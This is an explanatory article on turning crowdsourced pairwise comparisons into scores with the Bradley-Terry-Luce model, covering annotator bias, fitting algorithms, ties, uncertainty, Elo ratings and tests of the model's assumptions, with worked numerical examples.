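# Scores from crowdsourced pairwise comparisons: the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and annotator bias

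## What is a pairwise comparison, and why ask crowd workers for one?

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and picks the one that has more of some quality. Researchers use these comparisons to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as how friendly a speaker seems, how toxic an online comment is, or how helpful a chatbot's answer is. They often crowdsource the work, which means splitting a large job into very small tasks and paying many people online to do some of them. A statistical model, often the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model, then converts the choices into a numerical score for each item. Researchers use the scores to rank the items or to label data for training a machine-learning system.

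In a typical task, an annotator (a person who makes the comparisons) watches two short videos of people talking to a camera and says which speaker seems friendlier, without having to say how friendly either one is. Chen, Escalera and colleagues (2016) used such comparisons to label 10,000 clips with personality traits in *Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings*.

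Asking workers to rate each video's friendliness from 1 to 10 looks simpler and cheaper than asking them to compare videos in pairs. If one person rates each video, 10,000 videos need 10,000 ratings, but they form 49,995,000 possible pairs. Comparing takes more work even though a study can use a small fraction of those pairs. Researchers accept the extra work because ratings from different people are hard to put on one scale.

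### The calibration problem

Two people can see the same friendliness in a speaker but give different scores because one is stricter, or because one uses the whole scale while the other stays between 4 and 7. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, call this miscalibration and illustrate it with two reviewers who each score one item. If a lenient reviewer always gives scores between 0.6 and 1, and a stringent one always stays between 0 and 0.4, the lenient reviewer's item gets the higher score whatever its quality. The difference between reviewers can also vary along the scale. In another example, one reviewer's 0.2 corresponds to the other's 0.1, but the same reviewer's 0.3 corresponds to the other's 0.9, so adding a constant to either person's scores would not make them match.

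The usual remedy is to estimate each person's rating habits and subtract them. Simple versions fit one number per person for a constant shift, and slightly richer ones add a second for how far the person stretches the scale. Both need a fair number of ratings from each person. Suppose a worker rates three videos and gives 3, 4 and 3. The worker may be harsh, or may have drawn three unfriendly speakers, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. Chen and colleagues turned to pairwise comparisons because crowdsourcing tends to involve many workers who contribute only a few labels each. Conference reviewing has a similar problem. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, program chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalizing reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

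Raters still differ when they are experts and have been shown what each score means. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, rate 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. Before rating, each expert studied reference paintings that illustrated every score level, and could look back at them at any time. Individual experts' mean ratings still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Each panel of five saw different paintings, so some of the spread may come from the paintings, although the researchers drew every category from the same three quality tiers.

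### How a comparison removes harshness

Suppose video A deserves a 6 for friendliness and video B a 5. A harsh annotator takes 2 points off every score, and a lenient one adds 1.5.

| Annotator | Rating of A | Rating of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (−2) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Lenient (+1.5) | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1 |

If the harsh annotator rates A and the lenient one rates B, the ratings are 4 and 6.5, and the friendlier speaker loses by 2.5 points. If either annotator looks at both videos, A wins by 1. Writing h for the annotator's harshness, the cancellation is

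(6 + h) − (5 + h) = 1

for every value of h. An annotator who squeezes the scale to half its width would see a gap of only half a point, but would still put A first. More generally, any personal scale on which better items get higher numbers leaves the order intact.

This works only if one person judges both items and is equally harsh towards both. If an annotator is harsher on one kind of speaker than on another, that difference affects the comparison.

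Comparing two items cancels out a judge's passing moods as well as settled habits. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a judge in a slightly generous mood, to whom two handwriting specimens both seem a little better than usual. He also described an opposite effect, contrast, in which an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbor look worse and so exaggerates the gap. He expected contrast to be slight for things as complex as handwriting.

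Miscalibrated ratings still carry some information about which item is better. Wang and Shah proved that, with one score from each of two reviewers, it is possible to identify the better of two items more often than by random guessing, even under arbitrary miscalibration, provided that the items are assigned to the reviewers at random. Their method favors the item with the higher score, more strongly as the gap between the scores grows. One version picks that item with probability (1 + g/(1 + g))/2, where g is the gap. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, while a stringent reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The method is right 72% of the time when the lenient reviewer gets the better item and 36% of the time otherwise, which averages to 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Either reviewer would have ordered the items correctly every time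 if shown both. The proof also assumes that people's ratings agree with their own orderings. Wang and Shah warn that this may fail in crowd tasks, where workers spend very little time on each answer and often find it easier and faster to order items than to score them.

The painting study allows a direct check because the same experts used both methods on the same works. Zhao and colleagues used Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all rankings are identical, to measure how closely the experts' rankings agreed. It was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments, so the larger amount of comparison data alone does not explain the difference. However, comparing took about 108 expert-hours, while rating took about 7.

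Comparisons also lack the absolute level that ratings provide. A set of masterpieces and a set of poor paintings could produce the same pattern of wins and losses. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the order mainly from the comparisons and tied it to the 1–5 scale using ratings on which the experts closely agreed.

### The Bradley-Terry-Luce model

Annotators do not always choose the same item from the same pair, so the BTL model treats each choice as a matter of chance. It gives every item a latent score, an unobserved number on a single scale, and makes the probability of a win depend only on the gap between two scores. If videos A and B have latent scores a and b, then

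P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where e is about 2.718. A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The unit of these gaps is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds: a 73% chance means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) starts from an equivalent version, which gives each item a positive strength and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the pair's total strength. The strength is e raised to the power of the latent score. An item of strength 2.7 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 2.7/3.7, again 73%.

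It follows from this form that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B with odds of about 2.7 to 1, and B beats C with the same odds, the model puts the odds of A over C at about 7.4 to 1, or 88%, even if nobody ever compared A with C. Researchers can therefore leave most pairs out. A model with a separate probability for every pair of the 10,000 videos would have 49,995,000 unknowns. The BTL model has 9,999, one fewer than the number of videos, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, so the zero point is arbitrary. Researchers usually fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

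### Where the model came from

Thurstone had a slightly different model, in which each item calls up a momentary impression that varies around a typical value, and a person picks the item that makes the stronger impression. The impressions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. In the simplest version, which he called Case V, they vary equally for all items, so the normal curve alone converts the gap between two items' typical values into the probability that a person picks one over the other.

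The BTL model replaces the normal curve in Thurstone's model with the logistic curve, which makes little difference. If both models give 73% for a gap of 1, a gap of 2 gives 89% under Thurstone's and 88% under BTL. They differ a little more at larger gaps. At a gap of 4, the weaker item wins 0.7% of the time under Thurstone's model and 1.8% under BTL. Luce had published a table of the two models' predictions for pairs, and Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, describes those predictions as virtually identical.

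The logistic version first appeared in work on chess. Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician better known for set theory, wanted to rate players in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others. His paper, which scholars date to 1928 or 1929, gives the BTL formula and proposes choosing the player strengths that make the results most probable. He applied the method to the New York tournament of 1924. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, found no citation of the paper in this field before 1955. The Elo ratings that chess federations later adopted are based on the same model.

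Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the formula independently in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traces his interest to taste tests, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire if they have to judge many samples at a time. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. For example, someone who picks tea twice as often as coffee should still do so when milk is added to the menu. Applied to pairs, the axiom gives Bradley and Terry's formula, so the model is also named after Luce.

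### Error, harshness, bias and disagreement

Two annotators can give different answers for several reasons, which call for different treatment. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) presents a model that helps separate these reasons. In the model, an item has many observable features, and each annotator gives every feature a personal weight. The weighted features add up to an impression of, say, how toxic a comment is, and the annotator then turns that impression into an answer.

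Random error is inconsistency within one person. Zhao and colleagues included 30 repeated pairs in each expert's workload, and the experts gave the same answer between 78.3% and 93.3% of the time. Collecting more comparisons averages this error out.

Harshness affects how annotators turn their impressions into labels. Two annotators may both perceive a comment's toxicity as 5, but if one calls a comment toxic from 4 upwards and the other only from 6, their labels differ. A comparison doesn't require a threshold, so it removes this source of disagreement. However, in the model of Narimanzadeh and colleagues, annotators cannot reliably order two items whose toxicity seems nearly equal.

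Annotators can legitimately disagree because they give different weights to the same features. One counts profanity heavily and another barely at all, so they order a foul-mouthed joke and a polite insult differently. Pooling their answers can hide this disagreement. Bradley retells a 1952 example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, with each diet appearing in ten comparisons per judge. One judge chose the first diet once and the other two seven times each. The other judge chose the three diets seven, five and three times. The pooled counts are 8, 12 and 10 out of 20, which looks like near-indifference (a chi-square of about 1.1 on 2 degrees of freedom), but the test for a difference between the judges gives more than 8. The figures are rough because there are only 30 comparisons, but the pooled ranking clearly doesn't describe either judge's preferences.

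Annotator bias is a systematic influence on annotators' choices by something other than the quality the researcher wants to measure. In the toxicity example, it could be the ethnicity of the person in the profile picture. Formally, it is a weight on a feature, just like the weight on profanity. It counts as a bias because the researcher has decided that the feature should not matter, and the choices alone cannot show which features should matter. When annotators judge friendliness, most researchers would probably accept a preference for speakers who smile and many would reject a preference for younger speakers, but the two preferences look alike in the data. Unwanted weights that differ in direction between annotators can offset each other across a large pool, but a shared bias, the part common to the whole pool, does not average out. Thurstone had already made an exception for groups "split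 in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of what they judge.

### What the scores are for

Labeling subjective traits, as in the friendliness task, is one of several uses for pairwise comparisons. Political scientists use them to score texts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) draws on three such collections: 334 survey answers that crowd workers compared for fear of immigration, 935 campaign advertisements compared for negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings compared for grandstanding. The grandstanding collection used 38,348 pairs, well under 1% of those possible. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models from people's choices between two chatbots' answers.

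Developers also use the same formula to train reward models, which are language models that output a single score for a text. They train them on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, then use the scores to guide the training of a chatbot. Training a reward model minimizes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the BTL probability of each observed choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred answer 2 logits above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 logits below. Because a reward model computes its score from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has compared. Licht and colleagues found that, on their political texts, smaller models trained on as few as 1,000 pairs could match or outperform much larger models that they had only prompted for scores.

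## How are wins and losses turned into continuous scores?

A small example shows how a maximum-likelihood fit turns choices into scores. Suppose annotators compare each pair of three items, A, B and C, 15 times. A beats B 10 times to 5, B beats C 10 times to 5, and A beats C 12 times to 3. In total, A has 22 wins, B has 15 and C has 8.

### What the fit maximizes

For any proposed set of scores, the BTL formula gives the probability of each choice. If the choices are independent, multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole record. With equal scores every choice has a probability of 1/2, and the likelihood of all 45 choices is about 3 in 100 trillion. Such numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

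log-likelihood = Σ wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

wᵢⱼ is the number of times item i beat item j, and the sum covers every pair in both directions. Equal scores give a sum of −31.2. Scores of 0.69, 0 and −0.69 logits give −26.6, so the same record is about 100 times as probable under these scores as under equal ones. No other scores do better.

The reason becomes clear if we raise one item's score slightly and watch the log-likelihood. A win by i over j contributes sᵢ − ln(e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ), where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two scores. As sᵢ rises, this term grows at a rate of 1 − P(i beats j). A loss contributes a term that shrinks at a rate of P(i beats j). Adding up all of item i's comparisons gives

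slope for item i = Wᵢ − Σ nᵢⱼ P(i beats j)

where Wᵢ is the item's total number of wins and nᵢⱼ is the number of times it met item j. The sum on the right is the item's expected number of wins under the current scores. At the maximum the slope is zero for every item, so each item's observed wins equal its expected wins. In the example, A has a 2/3 chance against B and a 4/5 chance against C, so its expected wins are 10 + 12 = 22.

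This condition accounts for the strength of an item's opponents. Suppose annotators also compare a fourth item, D, but only with C, and D wins 10 times out of 15. The fit gives B and D the same score, even though D has won 67% of its comparisons and B only 50%, because half of B's comparisons were against A. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives this dependence on opponents as the reason simple win rates are not enough when annotators compare only some of the pairs.

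The condition also uses only each item's total wins, not how those wins are divided among its opponents. Suppose A had beaten B 12:3, B had beaten C 12:3, and A had beaten C only 10:5. The totals would still be 22, 15 and 8, so the scores would be the same. But A would do worse against C than B does, which no set of BTL scores can reproduce. To notice this, a researcher has to compare the fitted probabilities with the results for each pair.

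### Zermelo's algorithm

In general no formula gives the scores directly, so a computer approaches them by repeated correction. Zermelo's method works with strengths (e raised to the power of the score) and goes as follows:

1. Give every item a strength of 1.
2. For each of an item's opponents, divide the number of times they met by the sum of their two strengths. Add up the results.
3. Divide the item's total wins by that sum. This is its new strength.
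4. Once every item has a new strength, go back to step 2, and stop when the strengths no longer change.

In symbols, with πᵢ for the strength of item i,

new πᵢ = Wᵢ / Σ [nᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

which is the same as multiplying the old strength by observed wins over expected wins. An item that has won more often than its current strength predicts moves up, and one that has won less often moves down. At the start every item has 15 expected wins, so the first update gives A a strength of 22/15 = 1.467, B a strength of 15/15 = 1 and C a strength of 8/15 = 0.533. Only the ratios matter, so the table divides each row by C's strength.

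| Passes | Strengths A : B : C | Expected wins of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 1 | 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 | 19.9, 15.9, 9.2 |
| 2 | 3.50 : 2.04 : 1 | 21.1, 15.6, 8.3 |
| 3 | 3.76 : 2.03 : 1 | 21.6, 15.3, 8.1 |
| Limit | 4 : 2 : 1 | 22, 15, 8 |

The natural logarithms of 4, 2 and 1 are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. Subtracting 0.69 from each gives the scores 0.69, 0 and −0.69.

Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why a pass never makes the fit worse. The log-likelihood is hard to maximize because the term −ln(πᵢ + πⱼ) combines two unknown strengths. The algorithm in effect replaces this curve with a straight line that touches it at the current strengths. Because the curve bends upward, the line never rises above it, so the simplified function never exceeds the true log-likelihood and equals it at the current strengths. Maximizing the simplified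 function therefore raises the true log-likelihood too, unless the strengths are already at the maximum. Each strength has its own terms in the simplified function, so the division in step 3 can find its best value separately. Hunter proves that the process reaches the single maximum from any starting point, as long as a maximum with finite scores exists.

Zermelo's algorithm can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same maximum condition into a different update:

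new πᵢ = Σ [wᵢⱼ πⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)] / Σ [wⱼᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

Newman's version leads to the same scores as Zermelo's but takes fewer passes. On simulated data with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, Zermelo's version needed an average of 1,270 passes to reach high accuracy, and Newman's needed 12. Newman also tested both on people's judgments of which of two photographed faces looked older. With 9,097 photographs and 247,531 comparisons, Zermelo's version needed 911 passes and Newman's needed 22.

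The faster update works reliably if the program updates one item at a time and uses each new strength immediately, but it may never settle if all the strengths change at once. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (Han, Lu and Xu, 2026) analyzes this problem. For example, if one item beats another in 10 of 15 comparisons, the correct ratio of their strengths is 2. Updating them in turn gives this ratio straight away, but updating them together makes it alternate between 1 and 4 forever.

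For small problems, researchers can fit the BTL model with a standard statistics package because, as Hunter notes, the model is a form of logistic regression. Each comparison becomes a row of data with +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Packages often use Newton's method, which uses both the slope and the curvature of the log-likelihood. Newman considers it typically the fastest option when there are only a few items, but the work per step grows with the cube of the number of items.

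### Fixing the zero

The data determine only the gaps between scores, so the researcher has to choose where to put zero. One option is to set a reference item's score to 0. Another is to make the scores sum to 0, as in the example. The second option sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so an item's strength equals its odds of beating an item of average score. A, with a strength of 2, has odds of 2 to 1 against an average item.

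The choice affects how uncertain each score looks, but not the ranking or the gaps. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) proves that the sum-to-zero rule gives the smallest total variance of the estimated scores. In the A-B-C example, that total is 0.22, compared with 0.46 if C is the reference. An item with few comparisons is a particularly bad reference, because its uncertainty spreads to all the other scores.

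For example, Hunter analyzed the 2002 NASCAR season using an extension of the model from pairs to whole race results, and set the score of a driver who had entered only one race to 0. All the other drivers in the published table have standard errors above 1 logit, including several who entered all 36 races.

### Rescaling to the range 0 to 1

Logits are unfamiliar to most people, and training targets often lie between 0 and 1. For the First Impressions competition, described in *ChaLearn LAP 2016* (Ponce-López, Chen and colleagues, 2016), crowd workers compared the 10,000 video clips. Contestants predicted a value between 0 and 1 for each of five personality traits. The organizers also turned each trait into a yes-or-no label by splitting the values at 0.5.

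The simplest way to reach this range is min–max rescaling, which subtracts the lowest score and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest:

rescaled score = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 gives A, B and C scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. This keeps their order and the relative sizes of the gaps, but readers can't convert a gap into a win probability unless the researcher also publishes the original range. In this dataset, a gap of 0.5 equals 0.69 logits, or odds of 2 to 1, but that conversion doesn't apply to other datasets.

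The result also depends heavily on the two most extreme items. Suppose the dataset also had an item with an eighth of B's strength, or a score of −2.08. A would still be at 1, but B would move from 0.5 to 0.75 and C from 0 to 0.5, even though their strengths hadn't changed. After min–max rescaling, a cut at 0.5 therefore splits the items at the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores. It may not put half the items on each side, and it doesn't mark the point where annotators would start to call a speaker friendly.

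Rescaling each trait separately makes comparisons between traits misleading. Suppose the scores above are for friendliness, and the same three speakers score 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for organization. Both sets become 1, 0.5 and 0, but A beats C 80% of the time on friendliness and only 55% on organization. A speaker with 0.8 for friendliness and 0.6 for organization is therefore not necessarily more friendly than organized, and a prediction error of 0.1 can be large on one trait and small on the other. Ponce-López and colleagues' final accuracy measure divides the errors on each trait by that trait's own spread, which makes the errors comparable across traits but not the scores.

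A gap of 1 logit between two items means the same odds of winning on every trait, although each trait has its own zero. To get numbers between 0 and 1 that keep this meaning, a researcher can report each item's probability of beating an average item. This probability is 0.67 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.33 for C.

### Items that win every comparison

Suppose A had beaten B in all 15 of their meetings and had met nobody else. A gap of 2 logits gives this record a log-likelihood of −1.90, a gap of 4 gives −0.27 and a gap of 6 gives −0.04. Every increase improves the fit. At a maximum, A's expected wins would have to equal its 15 observed wins, but they stay below 15 at any finite gap. A's maximum-likelihood score is therefore infinite, and the score of an item that loses every time is minus infinity. The same happens to a group of items whose members win every comparison with outsiders.

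Items with few comparisons often win or lose all of them. An item with an 80% chance of winning each comparison will win five out of five about a third of the time. Such items can be left out, unless every item needs a label. Hunter, for example, dropped four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered.

The usual alternative is a prior, which is an assumption about plausible scores that the researcher adds to the data. Newman recommends a prior in which an item's chance of beating an average item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is mathematically equivalent to adding two fictitious comparisons for each item, one win and one loss against an opponent whose score is fixed at 0, so no item has a perfect record. An item that won all 15 of its comparisons with average opponents would then have 16 wins and 1 loss, and a score of ln 16 = 2.77.

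The prior matters most for items with little data. In the A-B-C example, where each item has 30 comparisons, it only moves A and C from ±0.69 to ±0.65. For items with fewer comparisons, it can change the order. Suppose one item wins 3 of 3 comparisons against average opponents and another wins 14 of 15. Maximum likelihood puts the first item infinitely far ahead. With the fictitious comparisons, the records become 4:1 and 15:2, the scores become 1.39 and 2.01, and the second item leads. This order seems sensible because three wins are weak evidence.

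Aczel and colleagues instead put a gamma prior on the strengths. In Zermelo's update, this prior adds one constant to the wins and another to the sum they are divided by. A researcher can make the prior flatter to reduce its influence, but Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, showed that fitting can become arbitrarily slow as the prior gets flatter.

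### Ties

The basic model has no outcome for an annotator who can't choose, although many tasks allow that answer. In *Performance Metric* (2016), a forum thread started by ayushrai, an organizer of the First Impressions competition said that workers could give a neutral answer. Chatbot Arena offers voters two such buttons, "tie" and "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). A "both are bad" vote contains information about absolute quality, which the model cannot use because it only represents differences between items.

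Researchers can drop ties or count each one as half a win for both items, as in chess. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) instead enters each tie as two comparisons with opposite results. The choice affects the scores. If A beats B 10 times, loses 5 times and ties 6 times, dropping the ties leaves 10:5 and a gap of 0.69 logits. Half-wins give 13:8 and a gap of 0.49, and double entry gives 16:11 and a gap of 0.37. Double entry also counts one answer twice, which makes the scores look more certain than they are.

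Two older extensions of the model treat a tie as a third possible outcome with its own probability. In the version by Rao and Kupper from 1967, a judge estimates the gap between the two items with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is smaller than a threshold. In Davidson's version from 1970, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in the ratio

πᵢ : πⱼ : θ√(πᵢπⱼ)

where θ sets how common ties are. In both versions the fit estimates the threshold or θ together with the strengths, and ties are most likely between evenly matched items. The table sets both so that equal items tie a third of the time, then shows what happens if one item is four times as strong as the other.

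| Model | Stronger item wins | Tie | Weaker item wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Davidson | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Among comparisons that produce a winner, the stronger item wins four times as often as the weaker one under Davidson's model, as in the basic model, but six times as often under Rao and Kupper's. Strengths from the two models therefore don't mean quite the same thing. Davidson's model also keeps a version of the maximum condition, in which each item's wins plus half its ties must equal the expected value of that total.

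### How certain the scores are

The log-likelihood's curvature shows how precisely the data determine a score. If the peak is sharp, even a small change in the score makes the record much less probable. If it is flat, a wide range of scores fits almost equally well. Inverting the matrix of curvatures gives approximate variances, and their square roots are the standard errors. With only two items the calculation is short. The standard error of the gap is

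1 / √(n p (1 − p))

where n is the number of comparisons and p the probability that the first item wins. For A and B on their own, with n = 15 and p = 2/3, it is 0.55. Adding C's comparisons lowers it to 0.46, because the results of A against C and B against C contain indirect evidence about A and B.

In the full example, the standard errors of the three scores are 0.28, 0.26 and 0.28, so an approximate 95% interval for A runs from 0.15 to 1.24. The standard error of the gap between A and B is 0.46. Treating the two scores' errors as independent would give 0.38, which is too small because, under the sum-to-zero rule, an error that raises one score tends to lower the others. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.21 to 1.59, so 45 comparisons are not enough to tell whether A is better than B.

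Hunter warns against treating a standard error as the true spread of the estimates over repeated studies. That spread has no finite value, because in some repetitions the item would win or lose every comparison and get an infinite score.

Many researchers prefer the bootstrap, which uses the data to imitate repeated studies. A program draws comparisons at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new record of the same size. It then refits the model to the new record and repeats both steps many times. The middle 95% of an item's refitted scores forms its interval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the procedure with 1,000 repetitions. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) used 100, which leaves only two or three refitted scores beyond each end of the interval, so the ends are imprecise.

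Infinite scores can still occur with the bootstrap. Any given comparison is missing from about 37% of resamples, so an item that has lost only once has a perfect record in just as many. Without a prior, the upper end of its interval is therefore infinite.

Resampling must also match how the researchers collected the data. Aczel and colleagues used resampling to check how often the same item came first, but advised caution about two datasets whose collectors had chosen pairs selectively, for example by how much information they expected each pair to provide. When each annotator makes many comparisons, it is safer to resample whole annotators, because one person's answers may share quirks. Neither standard errors nor the bootstrap can detect a bias that annotators share, because it is present in the original data and in nearly every resample.

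### Elo as a running version of the fit

Some studies of crowdsourced labels use Elo ratings instead of a full fit. Narimanzadeh and colleagues are an example. Elo goes through the comparisons one at a time. After each one it changes item i's rating by

k × (result − P(i beats j))

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and k is a fixed step size. The opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. An expected win therefore moves the ratings a little and an upset moves them a lot. Chess federations multiply the ratings by about 174, so that odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 points.

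The bracket is the slope of the log-likelihood for a single comparison. The full fit finds the scores at which these slopes sum to zero over the whole record, while Elo takes a small step along the slope after each comparison, a method called stochastic gradient ascent. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, shows that Elo's update matches this method exactly only for the logistic curve. Arpad Elo originally used the normal curve, for which the match is approximate, though Szczecinski considers the difference unimportant in practice.

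Elo ratings keep moving and depend on the order of the comparisons because the step size never shrinks. Suppose A and B start at 0, each wins once, and k is 1 logit. If A wins first, A rises to 0.5 and B falls to −0.5. A now has a 73% chance of winning, so losing the second comparison lowers its rating by 0.73, to −0.23. If A loses first, it ends at +0.23. The full fit gives 0 in both cases. With k = 0.1, the final ratings are only about 0.002 from 0, but ratings then need many more comparisons to move away from their starting values. Szczecinski examined six years of the FIFA men's football ranking, which uses Elo, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged.

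Elo can still be accurate with enough data. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that it estimates the BTL scores at a rate competitive with the best known methods. It also suits players whose skill changes, since recent results gradually replace old ones. But a video clip's friendliness doesn't change between comparisons, and researchers usually have all the results before they compute any scores. In that situation, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends the full fit, which uses all the comparisons at once and gives the same scores regardless of their order.

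## What has to be true for the scores to be valid?

Maximum-likelihood fitting produces scores from almost any record of wins and losses, even one that the BTL model describes badly. For the scores to be valid, the items must lie on a single scale, the probability that one item beats another must be a logistic function of the difference between their scores, and the choice between two items must not depend on what other items are available. Annotators must also choose independently and be interchangeable, and pairs must be assigned to them at random.

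### A single scale

The model gives each item a single score, so the odds that A beats C must equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84% of the time.

Rules of this kind are called stochastic transitivity. The weak form requires only that A beat C at least half the time. The strong form requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever is higher, which here means at least 70%. A result of 55% would satisfy only the weak form, while 75% would satisfy both and still contradict BTL. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that the strong form holds for BTL and for similar models with other curves, such as Thurstone's.

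Real choices can violate even the weak form. Suppose friendliness depends on three cues, and three speakers rate as follows:

| Speaker | Smile | Voice | Eye contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An annotator who notices one cue at random in each comparison will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Some guessing would bring all three figures down to 60%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise explains that cycles in human preferences arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

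With 100 comparisons per pair, each speaker in the 60% cycle wins 60 + 40 = 100 times. Equal scores also predict 100 wins each, so they satisfy the maximum condition, and the fit gives all three speakers the same score, as it would if the annotators had tossed coins.

The results for each pair do show the difference. A chi-square test adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over all the counts. The total is 12 with 1 degree of freedom (three pairs minus two free scores). Chance alone would produce a total this large in about 1 in 1,900 studies. With only 10 comparisons per pair, the same percentages give a total of 1.2, which chance alone would exceed 27% of the time.

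Counting cycles is a weaker test of fit than the one in Singh and Davidov (2026), *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, which adds up the squared differences between the observed and fitted results. The paper splits preferences into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they cannot. In a simulation with 30 items, 10 comparisons per pair and two built-in cycles, the paper's test detected the misfit 82% of the time, compared with 8% for the traditional count of cyclic triples. The simulated outcomes were margins of victory, which carry more information than binary choices, and Singh and Davidov describe better tests for binary data as an open problem.

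A study that finds no significant cycles may simply have too little data. The test in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore assumes that weak transitivity fails unless the data show otherwise. If A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60% of comparisons, Toyoda's formula requires about 105 comparisons per pair to confirm transitivity at the 5% level. Few crowdsourced datasets compare every pair that often.

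### The logistic curve

Suppose annotators click at random in one comparison out of five and otherwise follow the BTL model. If A is 2 logits above B and B is 2 logits above C, A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C equally often. From those two rates, BTL would predict that A beats C 94% of the time, but the random clicks lower the actual rate to 89%. The order is still correct because a larger gap still means more wins.

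To check the curve, a researcher can group pairs by their predicted win probability and compare each group's prediction with its actual win share. Random clicking would make favorites win less often than predicted in the most lopsided pairs. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) provides a formal test for any specified curve, including the logistic and the normal. If annotators judge every pair, the smallest departure that such a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk), where n is the number of items and k is the number of comparisons per pair. Quadrupling the number of items therefore halves the smallest detectable departure, even if k stays the same. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) had derived the same rate for BTL.

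### Independence from other alternatives

A pairwise task shows only two items, so Luce's axiom about other options matters there mainly through the chain rule for odds. Near-copies can break this rule. Suppose A and A′ are two clips of the same speaker, who smiles slightly more in A′, and annotators choose A′ over A 90% of the time. They split evenly between A and B, a clip of a very different speaker. BTL then predicts that they will choose A′ over B 90% of the time, but with only a slightly broader smile, they would probably choose it just over 50% of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu made this objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music.

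*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the chain rule on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. For each pair of AI models, it compared the head-to-head log-odds with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. If the rule holds, plotting the first against the second gives a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.10 for models from the same lab, 1.23 for different sizes of the same generation and 1.28 for versions of the same model. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, but their results against other models implied 60.3%.

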